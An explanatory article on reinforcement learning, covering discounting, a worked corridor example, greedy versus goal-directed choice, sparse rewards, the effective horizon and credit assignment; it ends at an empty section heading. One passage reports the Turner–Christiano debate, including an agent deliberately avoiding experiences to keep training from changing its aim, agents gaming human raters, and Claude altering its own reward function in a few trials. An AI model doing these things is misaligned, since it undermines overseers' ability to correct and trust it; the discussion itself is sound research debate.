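# Goal-directed behaviour and greedy optimisation: how agents pursue distant goals, and when they need intermediate rewards

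## Rewards, values and an agent in a corridor

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that an agent chooses for the outcome it leads to. Greedy optimisation means taking whichever option scores highest at each step. The two often lead to the same action. They lead to different actions when the agent can reach the best outcome only by first accepting a penalty or going through a long stretch without reward, because an agent that always takes the highest-scoring next step will never get that far. Most of the precise terms for this problem come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from numerical scores by trial and error. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a board game or a language model that types commands into a computer.

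At any moment the agent is in some state, meaning the parts of its situation that affect what can happen next. It takes an action, and the environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns a new state and a number called the reward. A negative reward is a penalty. This repeats until the attempt ends. Papers call each attempt an episode or a rollout. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and it can be anything from a small lookup table to a large neural network.

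The agent's task is to get a high return, the sum of all the rewards in an attempt. Later rewards usually count for less, depending on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 20 that is four steps away counts as about 13.1, and with γ = 0.5 it counts as 1.25.

A reward comes with a single step. Value looks further: the value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. Since returns build up one step at a time, a single equation links the value of each state to the value of the next:

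V(s) = r + γ · V(s′)

Here r is the reward for the step out of state s, and s′ is the state that step leads to. This is the Bellman equation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) derives it the same way, by writing the return from a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state. When chance is involved, both terms on the right become averages over the possible outcomes. Calculating the right-hand side for a particular action gives the Q-value of that action in state s.

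### The corridor

An agent starts at S0 in a corridor of five states, S0 to S4. Going left from S0 gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Going left from any other state gives 0 and also ends the attempt. Going right gives a reward of −1 and moves the agent to the next state, except at S4, where it gives 20 and ends the attempt. Without discounting, the total reward is 16 for going right all the way and 1 for going left at S0.

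We can calculate the best values for γ = 0.9 by working backwards from the far end. From S4 the agent collects 20 and nothing follows, so S4 is worth 20. Moving from S3 to S4 gives a reward of −1, so S3 is worth −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. The same step gives −1 + 0.9 × 17 = 14.3 for S2, then 11.87 for S1 and 9.68 for S0. Going right is therefore worth far more than the reward of 1. The table shows the same calculation with γ = 0.5.

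| State | Left pays | Right pays | Q-value of right, γ = 0.9 | Q-value of right, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 1 | −1 | 9.68 | −0.63 |
| S1 | 0 | −1 | 11.87 | 0.75 |
| S2 | 0 | −1 | 14.3 | 3.5 |
| S3 | 0 | −1 | 17 | 9 |
| S4 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The corridor is the same in both columns, but the best first move differs. With γ = 0.5, walking has a Q-value of −0.63 at the start, so taking the 1 is optimal for an agent that discounts this steeply, even when it accounts for every later reward. If the same agent started at S1, it would walk to the end, since 0.75 is better than 0. The best first move from the original start changes from taking the 1 to walking when γ rises above about 0.64.

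Both columns assume that the agent keeps going right once it has started, but a value always depends on the agent's policy. Suppose that an agent with γ = 0.9 tosses a coin in every state. S4 is then worth 10, S3 is worth 4, S2 is worth 1.3 and S1 is worth less than 0.1. The first step to the right then has a Q-value of −0.92. An agent that judges this step by how its own attempts tend to turn out will rate it as a mistake, and that rating is accurate as long as the agent keeps tossing the coin.

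Researchers have long used tasks of this shape to test whether a learning agent explores far enough. In RiverSwim, which Strehl and Littman described in 2008, the agent swims through a chain of six states against a current that may carry it back. In the *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) version, the agent gets a reward of 5 for going left in the first state, 10,000 for going right in the last, and nothing otherwise. The deep-sea task of *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) puts a chest in the bottom right-hand corner of a grid. The agent drops one row per step and moves one column left or right, so a single move left puts the chest out of reach. At the start, it also doesn't know which of its two actions means "right" in each cell. In the version that *Space-sampled Value Decay* uses, each move right carries a small penalty and the treasure gives a reward of 1. The penalties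 total only 0.01, so nearly all the difficulty lies in finding the treasure. The "Deceptive N-Chain" in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) is closest to the corridor. One action in its first state gives a reward of 0.01 as a lure and ends the attempt. The corridor combines such a lure with a penalty that an agent would notice, since it must lose 4 points to gain 20.

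### Three agents that take the 1

Imagine three agents that all go left at S0. From outside they look alike.

One agent has γ = 0.5 and a perfect map, but it takes the 1 because it discounts the distant 20 too heavily. Another has γ = 0.9 but has never been to S4. It once went right, received −1, then turned back at S1 with no further reward, so it now values going right at −1. The third also has γ = 0.9 and stores the correct value of 9.68 for going right, but something else determines its action, such as habit or the size of the next reward. An agent can therefore miss a distant reward because it gives the reward too little weight, has not found it, or has learned its value but does not use that value to choose.

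The steep discounter makes no error. Wanting it to walk down the corridor means wanting it to have different preferences, and rewarding it for walking would change the task. How agents reach distant goals is therefore a question about the other two, which need different remedies. One lacks information because it has never seen S4, but more information would not help the other, which already has it.

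Experimenters have found something like the agent that knows and still goes left in language models. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma2 27B a set of bandit problems, in which a player picks repeatedly among several options ("arms") with unknown average rewards. They asked the model to write out a standard algorithm that scores each arm by combining its reward so far with a bonus for having been tried seldom. The player should then pick the arm with the highest score. Over 64 problems of 50 steps each, the model's written working identified the right arm 87% of the time. But when the working was correct, the model picked that arm in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it picked the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried. This is good evidence of a gap between knowing and doing, but weaker evidence about distant goals, because a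 bandit gives a reward after every pull and no pull changes the rewards available from the next. The team also tested only small and medium-sized models.

Grid worlds are closer to the corridor, since each move determines which moves can come next. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in grid worlds described in text. They estimated the agents' beliefs about their situation from the agents' own reports and internal representations, and inferred from behaviour the value the agents put on each action. The agents often had information about states and values that their behaviour did not reliably reflect. The team notes that these measurements alone do not identify the cause of any particular failure.

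The loss caused by such a gap is harder to measure. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) is a benchmark in which an agent restocks an inventory for 26 simulated weeks while six hidden processes act on the system. Its starting criticism is that tests of long tasks show performance falling but mostly cannot show why. An agent may have misjudged the situation, or judged it well and acted badly. To measure the loss from the second kind of failure, *STOCKTAKE* compares the agent with a reference policy that lacks the same information. Comparing it with an all-knowing policy would count the agent's ignorance as a failure to act well. In the corridor, that would mean blaming an agent that has never seen S4 for ignoring the 20.

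### Sparse reward, dense reward and a common claim

A reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step, and dense when it distinguishes better steps from worse ones along the way. Language-model agents usually get sparse rewards. According to *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), most of their tasks give a single reward at the end. If an agent edits forty files and the final test fails, a reward of zero doesn't show which edit was at fault. Working out which earlier actions caused a later result is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the attempt gets longer and the rewards get fewer.

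Sparsity can also be defined by counting moves. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) define reward density as the share of all possible moves in a task that give more than the most common reward, which is usually zero. A task has sparse reward if that share is above zero but far below one. They then show that density is a poor guide to difficulty. They built a small map with 101 possible moves, of which 3 reached the goal and were rewarded, for a density of about 0.03. They blocked up to four of the unrewarded moves, one after another. Each blocked move raised the density slightly, since the 3 rewarded moves were now a larger share of the total, but it also made the goal harder to reach. Over 200,000 steps of random wandering, the share of attempts that reached the goal fell as density rose.

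The corridor shows another weakness of counting. With zero as the base, its density is 0.2, because 2 of its 10 possible moves have positive rewards, and one of those is the lure. Every step to the right except the last has a reward of −1, but these nonzero rewards don't help the agent. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) gives a more useful test, which is whether the reward for the next step alone ranks the available actions correctly. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the corridor fails this test at four of its five states and passes only at S4, where the better action also has the higher immediate reward. When people call a long task sparse, they usually mean this lack of guidance, whether or not the rewards are literally zero.

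The usual response is to add intermediate rewards, which the agent receives before it reaches the final goal. The common claim is that long-horizon objectives need them, where the horizon is the number of steps over which consequences count. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) says it is "widely recognized" that goal-only reward is inferior. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) starts from the premise that reward for the outcome alone is "too coarse for long-horizon training". *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, argues that a failed attempt may contain much finished work that a single final score ignores, and that rewards for completed parts give the learner feedback before a long attempt is over.

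There are grounds for testing this rather than taking it as given. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward* supports its premise with a list of methods that assign credit more finely, but a method can improve on outcome-only training without showing that such training cannot work. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* itself warns that dense rewards are not all equally good. In its experiments an agent learned much more slowly from a dense reward that barely separated the best action from the next best than from one designed to separate them widely. (In the better design, incidentally, every intermediate reward was negative, so that the agent would not come to prefer them to the goal.)

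Training chatbots from human ratings also fits the claim poorly. The model receives only one score, after writing a whole answer, yet it learns well from this sparse reward. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that this works because the final score can be carried back to every earlier word, which makes it a dense learning signal, and because human judgements, though few, tend to be informative. But writing an answer is much simpler than a long task in which the surroundings respond to each action, so the success of chatbots does not settle whether agents need intermediate rewards.

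In the corridor, an agent with γ = 0.9 that has the right Q-values and acts on them goes right at S0, although every reward before the last is negative. It doesn't need positive rewards along the way. If intermediate rewards are necessary, they must be necessary for learning those Q-values or something that does the same job. Even then, "need" could mean that an agent without intermediate rewards will never learn the task, or only that it will take longer. A single agent that learned a long task from its final reward alone would refute the stronger version. Assessing the weaker version requires knowing how much longer the learning takes, how much effort the extra rewards require and what problems they cause.

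## Greedy choice and goal-directed choice

An agent is greedy if it takes the highest-scoring action at every step. This describes both the agent that walks the corridor because its Q-values are right and the agent that goes left for the reward of 1. They differ only in how they score actions. Researchers also call a training procedure greedy when it improves an agent by small local steps. Whether a greedy agent can reach a distant goal depends on which of these meanings of "greedy" is intended.

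### Three meanings of "greedy"

The simplest kind of greedy choice is to take the largest immediate reward. At S0 the agent compares immediate rewards of 1 and −1 and goes left. It would still go left if the final reward were 20 million, so there is no limit to how much reward it can miss by following this rule.

An agent can also be greedy for value. With γ = 0.9 and the optimal Q-values, it compares 1 with 9.68 at S0 and goes right. At each later state it compares 0 with a positive number and goes right again. It makes no plan, but its path is optimal because calculating each Q-value already took the later rewards into account. The same rule fails if the Q-values are wrong. With the coin-tosser's values, for example, the agent compares 1 with −0.92 at S0 and takes the 1.

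Even those poor values are useful. For the coin-tosser, going right has a Q-value of 0.17 at S1, 2.6 at S2, 8 at S3 and 20 at S4, while going left at any of them gives 0. An agent that is greedy on these values goes right everywhere except at S0. Under this better policy, S1 is worth 11.87 and going right at S0 is worth 9.68, so once the agent recalculates its values, a second round of greedy choice corrects the mistake at S0. This procedure is policy iteration, and with accurate values no round of it can make the policy worse. An agent with a map can run it without taking a step, but one that learns only from its own attempts may get stuck after the first round, because it now goes left at S0 and never returns to S1 to discover that S1 has become valuable.

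The remaining meaning applies to training. Deep reinforcement learning stores the policy or the Q-values in a neural network and usually trains it by gradient descent. The procedure estimates how a small change to each weight would affect the score, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that improves the score fastest. It doesn't account for where a series of such changes might lead.

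The corridor shows what this can produce. Suppose that the policy has a single adjustable number p, the probability of going right, and that p is the same in every state. With γ = 0.9, the expected return from S0 is

J(p) = 1 − 2p − 0.9p² − 0.81p³ − 0.729p⁴ + 13.122p⁵

This is 1 when p = 0, falls to about 0.04 near p = 0.49, and climbs to 9.68 at p = 1. From p = 0.5, a procedure that makes only small changes, each of which improves the policy, will raise p to 1 and produce an agent that accepts four penalties in a row. The procedure considers only small changes to the policy, but it evaluates each one by the return of the whole attempt, so it takes later rewards into account. From p = 0.4, the same procedure lowers p to 0 and produces an agent that takes the reward of 1.

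The outcome also depends on whether states share parameters. If each state has its own probability of going right, and all of them start at 0.5, going right at S0 is initially worth 1.92 less than going left. Small updates therefore cut the probability of going right there to zero before the later states have improved enough to make the walk worthwhile. With one shared p, what the agent learns at S4 also changes what it does at S0. Neural networks fall between these two cases, because most of their weights affect behaviour in many states.

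### What the trained agent pursues

Gradient descent can therefore produce an agent that waits for a distant reward. It is less clear what such an agent is pursuing. The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the optimisation during training from the optimisation an agent does when it chooses actions. If training stops, only the second kind continues. People keep learning as they act, so in them both happen at once.

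Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that being trained by reward is often confused with seeking reward. He described reward as changing the network so that the actions that led to it become more likely in similar situations. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever made it recognise the rubbish and pick it up. The robot need not represent the reward. Turner used "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward, and he expected training not to produce one. He limited this claim to methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly. He made an exception for value iteration, which updates a table of all states until the values settle, because a large reward anywhere in the table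 eventually changes the choice in every state.

He also rejects the common argument that training must yield agents that seek reward because it selects agents for high reward. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most humans don't make it their aim. If reward always comes with reaching a red door, selecting for reward is equally selecting for reaching red doors.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that gradient descent won't find perfect policies but thought Turner was concluding too much from that. He argued that if one policy scores better in training than another, that is strong evidence, though not proof, that gradient descent will find it. A policy that picks actions because they will be rewarded should score better than one that tries to complete the task, since in practice rewards never match the task exactly. He read Turner as saying that a local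 procedure can't produce thinking about reward in an agent that starts with none. But he pointed out that GPT-3 started with no understanding of what words mean and acquired it through gradient descent.

Turner answered that an agent may never explore the options that would change its aim. For example, suppose an agent has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries, and a blueberry worth 100 lies at the end of a maze. If the agent's own policy decides where it goes, it may never enter the maze, so no update will push it towards blueberries. A more sophisticated agent might stay out on purpose to avoid this change, as a person avoids an addictive drug. Another participant objected that an agent able to foresee the change would also foresee the reward of 100, and would go and get it. Christiano replied that gaps in exploration protect the original aim only if reward and task match almost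 perfectly in everything the agent does encounter. When human ratings supply the reward, an agent can nearly always gain a little by working out what the rater will like.

Turner and Christiano both accept that a greedy training process can produce a far-sighted agent. They disagree about how much training generalises from the situations an agent has met to those it hasn't. The corridor example can support either view. An agent with a separate probability for each state settles on the reward of 1, like Turner's raspberry-eater, but an agent with one probability shared across states may not. Turner has since moved some way towards Christiano's view. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen it. He still doubts that reward-seeking will appear unprompted,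 and cites an experiment by Anthropic in which its model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That is evidence only about tampering, since an agent could leave the reward function alone and still choose every action for the reward.

### When greed is enough

Greedy choice, which always takes the item with the largest immediate gain, has a guaranteed minimum performance in one large class of problems. In these problems, we must choose K items from a list, adding an item never lowers the total value, and returns diminish. *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization* defines diminishing returns to mean that an item adds at least as much value to a small collection as to a larger one that contains it. For example, a new radio mast adds less coverage when other masts already cover some of the same villages. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) proved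 in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* that greedy choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

At any point, adding all K items of the best collection would close the gap between the current total and the best possible total. Because returns diminish, one of those items would close at least 1/K of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After K greedy choices, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the original. This limit is a quarter when K is 2 and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as K grows.

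Suppose there are eight villages and money for two masts. A western mast reaches four villages, an eastern mast reaches the other four, and a central mast reaches five, two in the west and three in the east. A greedy planner picks the central mast first, then the western one, which adds two villages. Together they reach seven villages, only one fewer than the western and eastern masts would.

Adding a little search to greedy choice improves its guarantee. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied methods that try every possible starting set of q items and complete each one greedily. When choosing five items, greedy choice alone guarantees 67% of the best total, and trying every first item raises this to 75%. They also showed that no method can guarantee more with the same order of computation.

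The corridor does not meet the condition that all this depends on, because its steps make one another more valuable. Four steps to the right have negative total value without the fifth. Without discounting, an agent that is greedy for immediate reward gets 1 out of a possible 16.

### How far an agent has to search

An agent that greedily picks the action with the highest value needs good value estimates, which an untrained agent doesn't have. It can only act more or less at random and learn from the results. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) asked how often random behaviour gives good enough values. They assembled 155 environments without chance events: 67 based on Atari console games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of games and 33 MiniGrid puzzles on small grids. Attempts lasted 10 to 200 steps,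 with 3 to 18 actions to choose from. For each environment, they listed every reachable state, up to tens of millions, to calculate exact values.

In about two thirds of the environments, an agent acted optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value under a purely random policy. The team then trained PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy in small increments, for five million steps in each environment.

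| Is greedy choice on the random policy's values optimal? | PPO finds an optimal policy | PPO does not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the environments that have this property and 29% of those that lack it. In the 15 it solved without the property, searching a few steps ahead and then using the random policy's values was also enough. Much of what looks like long-term learning in these games is therefore learning which moves tend to turn out well when followed by random play. But researchers choose benchmarks partly because algorithms can make progress on them, so fewer than two thirds of tasks in general may have the property.

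To explain the remaining cases, Laidlaw and colleagues devised a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy. From the current state it tries every sequence of k actions. It completes each sequence m times with random actions and averages the returns. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence, moves one step on and repeats. With A actions and attempts of T steps, this takes T²·A^k·m steps in total. We can rewrite that as T²·A^H, where

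H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest H with which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. It depends on the search depth k and the number of completions m. The search depth has to grow when random play ranks the actions wrongly. The number of completions has to grow when random play ranks them correctly, but by such a small margin that only a large sample shows the difference.

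In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the agent needs to search many steps ahead. The next table gives the value of going right at S0 when the agent tries every sequence of k steps and then chooses its moves by coin toss. Going left gives 1.

| Steps of exhaustive search | Value of going right at S0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.92 | left |
| 2 | −0.85 | left |
| 3 | 0.21 | left |
| 4 | 3.12 | right |
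| 5 | 9.68 | right |

With four steps of search, the agent counts penalties worth 3.44 after discounting and reaches S4, where a random choice earns the 20 half the time. That chance is worth 6.56 at the start, so the net value is 3.12. A single random completion per sequence then finds the right policy half the time, so m = 1 and the effective horizon is 4, out of a full horizon of 5. With fewer steps of search, no number of completions reaches that success rate.

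Without the lure and the penalties, the 20 is the only reward in the corridor. Under random play, going right at S0 is then worth 0.82 and going left is worth 0, so a single step of search picks the correct action. The reward comes just as late as before, but no lure or penalty steers the agent away from it. Random play still rarely reaches the reward. Once the agent has gone right at S0, one random attempt in 16 succeeds, and in a corridor with 50 states it would be about one in 560 trillion.

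Laidlaw and colleagues compare imagined tasks with and without intermediate rewards. In one, only one exact sequence of actions gives any reward, and the effective horizon is about as long as the task itself. In another, every correct action gives a reward of 1, and the effective horizon is close to one step. When they withhold those rewards and give the total at the end, the effective horizon does not change. An attempt with seven correct actions still earns more than an attempt with six, so even random attempts show which actions help. By this measure, delaying a reward does not make a task harder if the reward still distinguishes better attempts from worse ones.

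The effective horizon also predicts fairly well how many steps algorithms need in practice. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2. Both PPO and DQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values with a neural network, solved this task in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives about 10^25. Across the environments that the algorithms solved, predictions from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with PPO's step counts and 0.74 with DQN's. The two algorithms' step counts correlated with each other at 0.77. The effective horizon was worse at predicting how much extra rewards would speed up learning, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, and an older measure predicted this better for DQN.

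Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete map of the environment, so it is better for explaining difficulty than for predicting it. It also ignores generalisation, which caused the difference between the two corridor agents trained by small steps. The original work left out chance too, but Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added it in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, with a 25% probability at each step that the environment repeats the previous action. In more than half of the environments, greedy choice on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best return. They also built a learner, SQIRL, that explores only at random and then searches a few steps ahead using values from a neural network. SQIRL also succeeded in 85% of the environments where PPO and DQN both did, and in none where both failed.

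### Choosing for the outcome

An agent can do all of this without having a goal in mind. A goal-directed agent chooses an action for its outcome, so its choice should change when the goal or the route to it changes. Psychologists contrast goal-directed choice with habit, which a familiar situation triggers more or less automatically. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020) takes this contrast from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning and adds that habits also adapt, but more slowly. The test of goal-directed choice is therefore whether it changes promptly, without more trial and error.

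Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two programs that play perfect noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks it up in a table. Watching them play ordinary games wouldn't reveal which is which. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second plays its old moves and loses. One reader objected that a goal must have gone into making the table. Shah agreed, but replied that this goal belongs to whoever built the table and need not be inside the program, and that it doesn't help predict what the program will do under new rules.

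An agent that is greedy on perfect values is a less obvious case. It reaches the end of the corridor every time. If the reward of 20 is changed to 0, the agent still has a value of 9.68 stored for going right at S0, so it walks to the end and loses 4 points. If it updates each value from the next state, the drop in value spreads back only one state per attempt, and the agent goes right at S0 five times before it goes left. An agent that recalculated its values from a map would go left as soon as the map changed. Greedy choice by value can therefore be goal-directed or habitual, depending on whether the agent recalculates the values or only remembers them.

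Animals can behave in the same way. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food worthless to it, for instance by letting it eat its fill. If the rat keeps pressing, the lever, rather than the food, is controlling its behaviour. The behaviour then fails the test even though the rat learned to press because of the food, just as the table-player's moves were once chosen to win.

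In the discussion of that essay, Shah argued that an agent can be goal-directed without using a model of the world. He said that several strong game-playing programs act without consulting a model and still look fairly goal-directed. He also accepted as partly goal-directed an agent that keeps its right hand on the wall of a maze. This agent has no map or plan, but it will still get out of a simple maze if we rearrange the walls. It can't stop at a particular corner if we ask it to. It therefore passes the test for changes of route but fails the one for changes of goal, which supports Shah's view that goal-directedness comes in degrees.

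### Looking inside two agents

Because behaviour alone can't show whether an agent that misses its goal had a bad map, two experiments looked for goals inside the agent.

One experiment used Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. A researcher used PPO to train a network of about 5 million weights for a billion steps, with rewards for a range of achievements. Many achievements depend on earlier ones, so an agent with a general ability to pursue goals should keep some record of its current goal. The researcher trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but no more so than probes given only the contents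 of the game screen. Pushing the internal activity in the directions the probes found did not make the agent pursue a different goal.

Editing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on narrower rewards, such as killing cows or making torches, then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the network, was enough to make the original match the retrained copy. When the researcher transplanted weights for two aims together, the agent mostly pursued both. Most likely, the agent had a separate set of reflexes for each aim, which training could strengthen independently, rather than a general planner that could be given a new goal. These results are preliminary, and a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

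That happened in the other experiment. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in grids shown in full as text. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floor to mazes. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on familiar layouts.

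The team then put a locked door across the route and a key elsewhere. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. It received no reward for picking up the key; its instructions only explained what keys and doors do. A goal-directed agent should adapt in this way when the route changes. But when the team removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The team suspects that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games.

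Arghal and colleagues studied how the model represented each grid by training probes to identify what each square contained. A linear probe was right for at most 39% of squares, whereas a small neural network reached about 70 to 75%. The decoded maps were blurred, but on average they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. The team concludes that many failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

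That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentage suggests. In an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so many wrong moves will fit a blurred map by chance. The real grid also explained slightly more of the model's moves than the decoded maps did, about 87% against 82.5%. The team attributes this to forcing each blurred position onto a single square.

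The model's activity also contained traces of plans. A decoder predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time from its activity just before it began to reason in writing, and 66.5% of the time from its activity after the reasoning. For runs of five moves or more, the activity from before the reasoning gave better predictions, though they were still poor. The decoder got all five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by guessing. But decoding a map or a plan from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. When the team altered the activity of single layers at the positions where the probes had read the map, the model's moves did not change. They changed only when the team altered every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or immediately before the model gave its move.

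## Why rare rewards are hard to learn from

The case for intermediate rewards rests on three premises. An agent with no other guidance must come across a reward by chance before it can learn from it. A pass or fail result at the end of an attempt contains very little information. The effect of an early action on the final result becomes harder to detect as attempts get longer. A proof or calculation supports each premise, but each depends on assumptions that many tasks do not meet.

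### Finding the reward by chance

When only one sequence of actions gives a reward, each failed attempt rules out only that sequence. With A actions to choose from at each of T steps, there are A^T sequences to search. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, in the worst case among tasks without chance events, any algorithm needs about A^T/2 attempts to have an even chance of finding the best policy. No algorithm does better in that case than trying the sequences one by one.

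An agent that tosses a coin at every step of the corridor reaches the reward of 20 in one attempt out of 32. In a corridor of twenty steps, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. Intermediate rewards reduce the number of attempts needed. If the longer corridor also has a reward at the tenth step, and the agent keeps to the route there after finding it, the agent needs about 1,000 attempts to find the first reward and another 1,000 to find the second. With a reward for every correct step, it needs only about 40 attempts in total.

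But the agent in this comparison chooses its actions at random and doesn't remember where it has been. The corridor has few states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Laidlaw and colleagues point to R-MAX, an algorithm that records what each action did in each state and seeks out those it has not yet tried. In a task without chance events, it needs at most S × A × T steps, where S is the number of states. That is 50 steps for the original corridor and 800 for the long one, without any intermediate rewards.

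A record of past states stops helping when the number of states grows exponentially. One example is a lock with twenty switches that gives no sign until all twenty are right. Writing can be another, because a language model's state is the whole text so far, so each different text is a different state. Even then, few tasks are as hard as the worst case, and the effective horizon measures how much easier a particular task is.

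The agent's starting policy matters just as much. The forum post *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity* includes a debate about a language model that has a 50% chance of getting each of twenty steps right, and so completes the task about once in a million attempts. One side expects reinforcement learning to make such a model reliable. But if the model trains only on this task and only the final result counts, it has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. If practice on shorter tasks had already raised its accuracy to 90% per step, it would succeed in 12% of its attempts and have plenty to learn from.

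### How much one result can teach

The information in a result depends on how uncertain the result was beforehand. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded provides, on average,

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, so a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and only when p is 0.5. For the coin-tosser in the five-step corridor, with p = 1/32, it carries 0.2 bits. When success has a chance of one in a million, it carries about 0.00002 bits. A success would be worth about 20 bits, but the agent nearly always gets the failure it expected.

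This is the twenty-step search problem measured in bits. Picking out one sequence from about a million takes 20 bits. The agent gains 0.00002 bits per attempt, so it needs about a million attempts.

The same arithmetic makes reinforcement learning look wasteful for language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text, so it learns something from every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that it learns about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a single number for an attempt that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. An attempt of 100,000 tokens provides at most one bit, compared with roughly 300,000 bits from pretraining on the same number of tokens. The model also has to generate the tokens in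 its attempt, and the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that this takes much more computation than reading them.

Counting bits in this way overstates the problem. Much of the information in a text concerns wording and facts that don't matter for the task, while the final result concerns exactly what the designer wants. The one-bit limit also applies only to the result. An agent in the corridor sees which states it passes through, a programming agent reads error messages, and both learn from this without any reward. A graded score can also carry more than one bit. Ten equally likely scores, for example, carry 3.3 bits. The information per attempt also rises as an agent improves, up to a success rate of 50%.

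### How far back a result can reach

Even an agent that succeeds fairly often has to work out which of its actions mattered. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proves a limit on this that applies to both factories and chains of reasoning. For example, a semiconductor wafer may go through many stages before anyone tests it. The manufacturer wants to find out from the final tests alone whether a particular stage works properly or introduces a fault.

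Just after that stage, good and faulty work lead to different probabilities for the wafer's condition. Emadi measures this difference with the χ²-divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Later stages shrink the difference because they sometimes repair a faulty wafer or spoil a good one. The retention rate η is the largest share of the difference that can survive one stage. If each stage has a 4% chance of turning a good wafer faulty or a faulty one good, η is (1 − 2 × 0.04)², or about 0.85.

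The losses multiply. If the initial difference is Δ² and k stages remain, the difference in the final results is at most η^k · Δ². The number of results needed to detect it therefore grows exponentially with k. Turning this around gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which n final results can still separate a good step from a bad one:

H_crit ≈ ln(n · Δ²) / ln(1/η)

With 10,000 wafers and Δ² = 0.2, the critical horizon is 47 steps if η is 0.85 and 72 steps if η is 0.90. Final tests are therefore insufficient for a 50-stage line if η is 0.85 but may be sufficient if it is 0.90, so a designer would need a good estimate of η. Doubling the number of wafers adds only about four steps to the horizon at 0.85 and between six and seven at 0.90.

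Many training methods for language models run several attempts from the same starting point and compare them. Emadi shows that this helps less than it seems to when the results are correlated. If any two results have a correlation of ρ, then W attempts are worth only

W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, 500 attempts are worth five. In a test on school mathematics problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 between a language model's attempts, and 16 of them were worth 2.2. Attempts that an agent samples independently from one fixed position do keep improving the estimate for that position. But they don't enlarge the difference that the agent is trying to detect.

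### Where to put checkpoints

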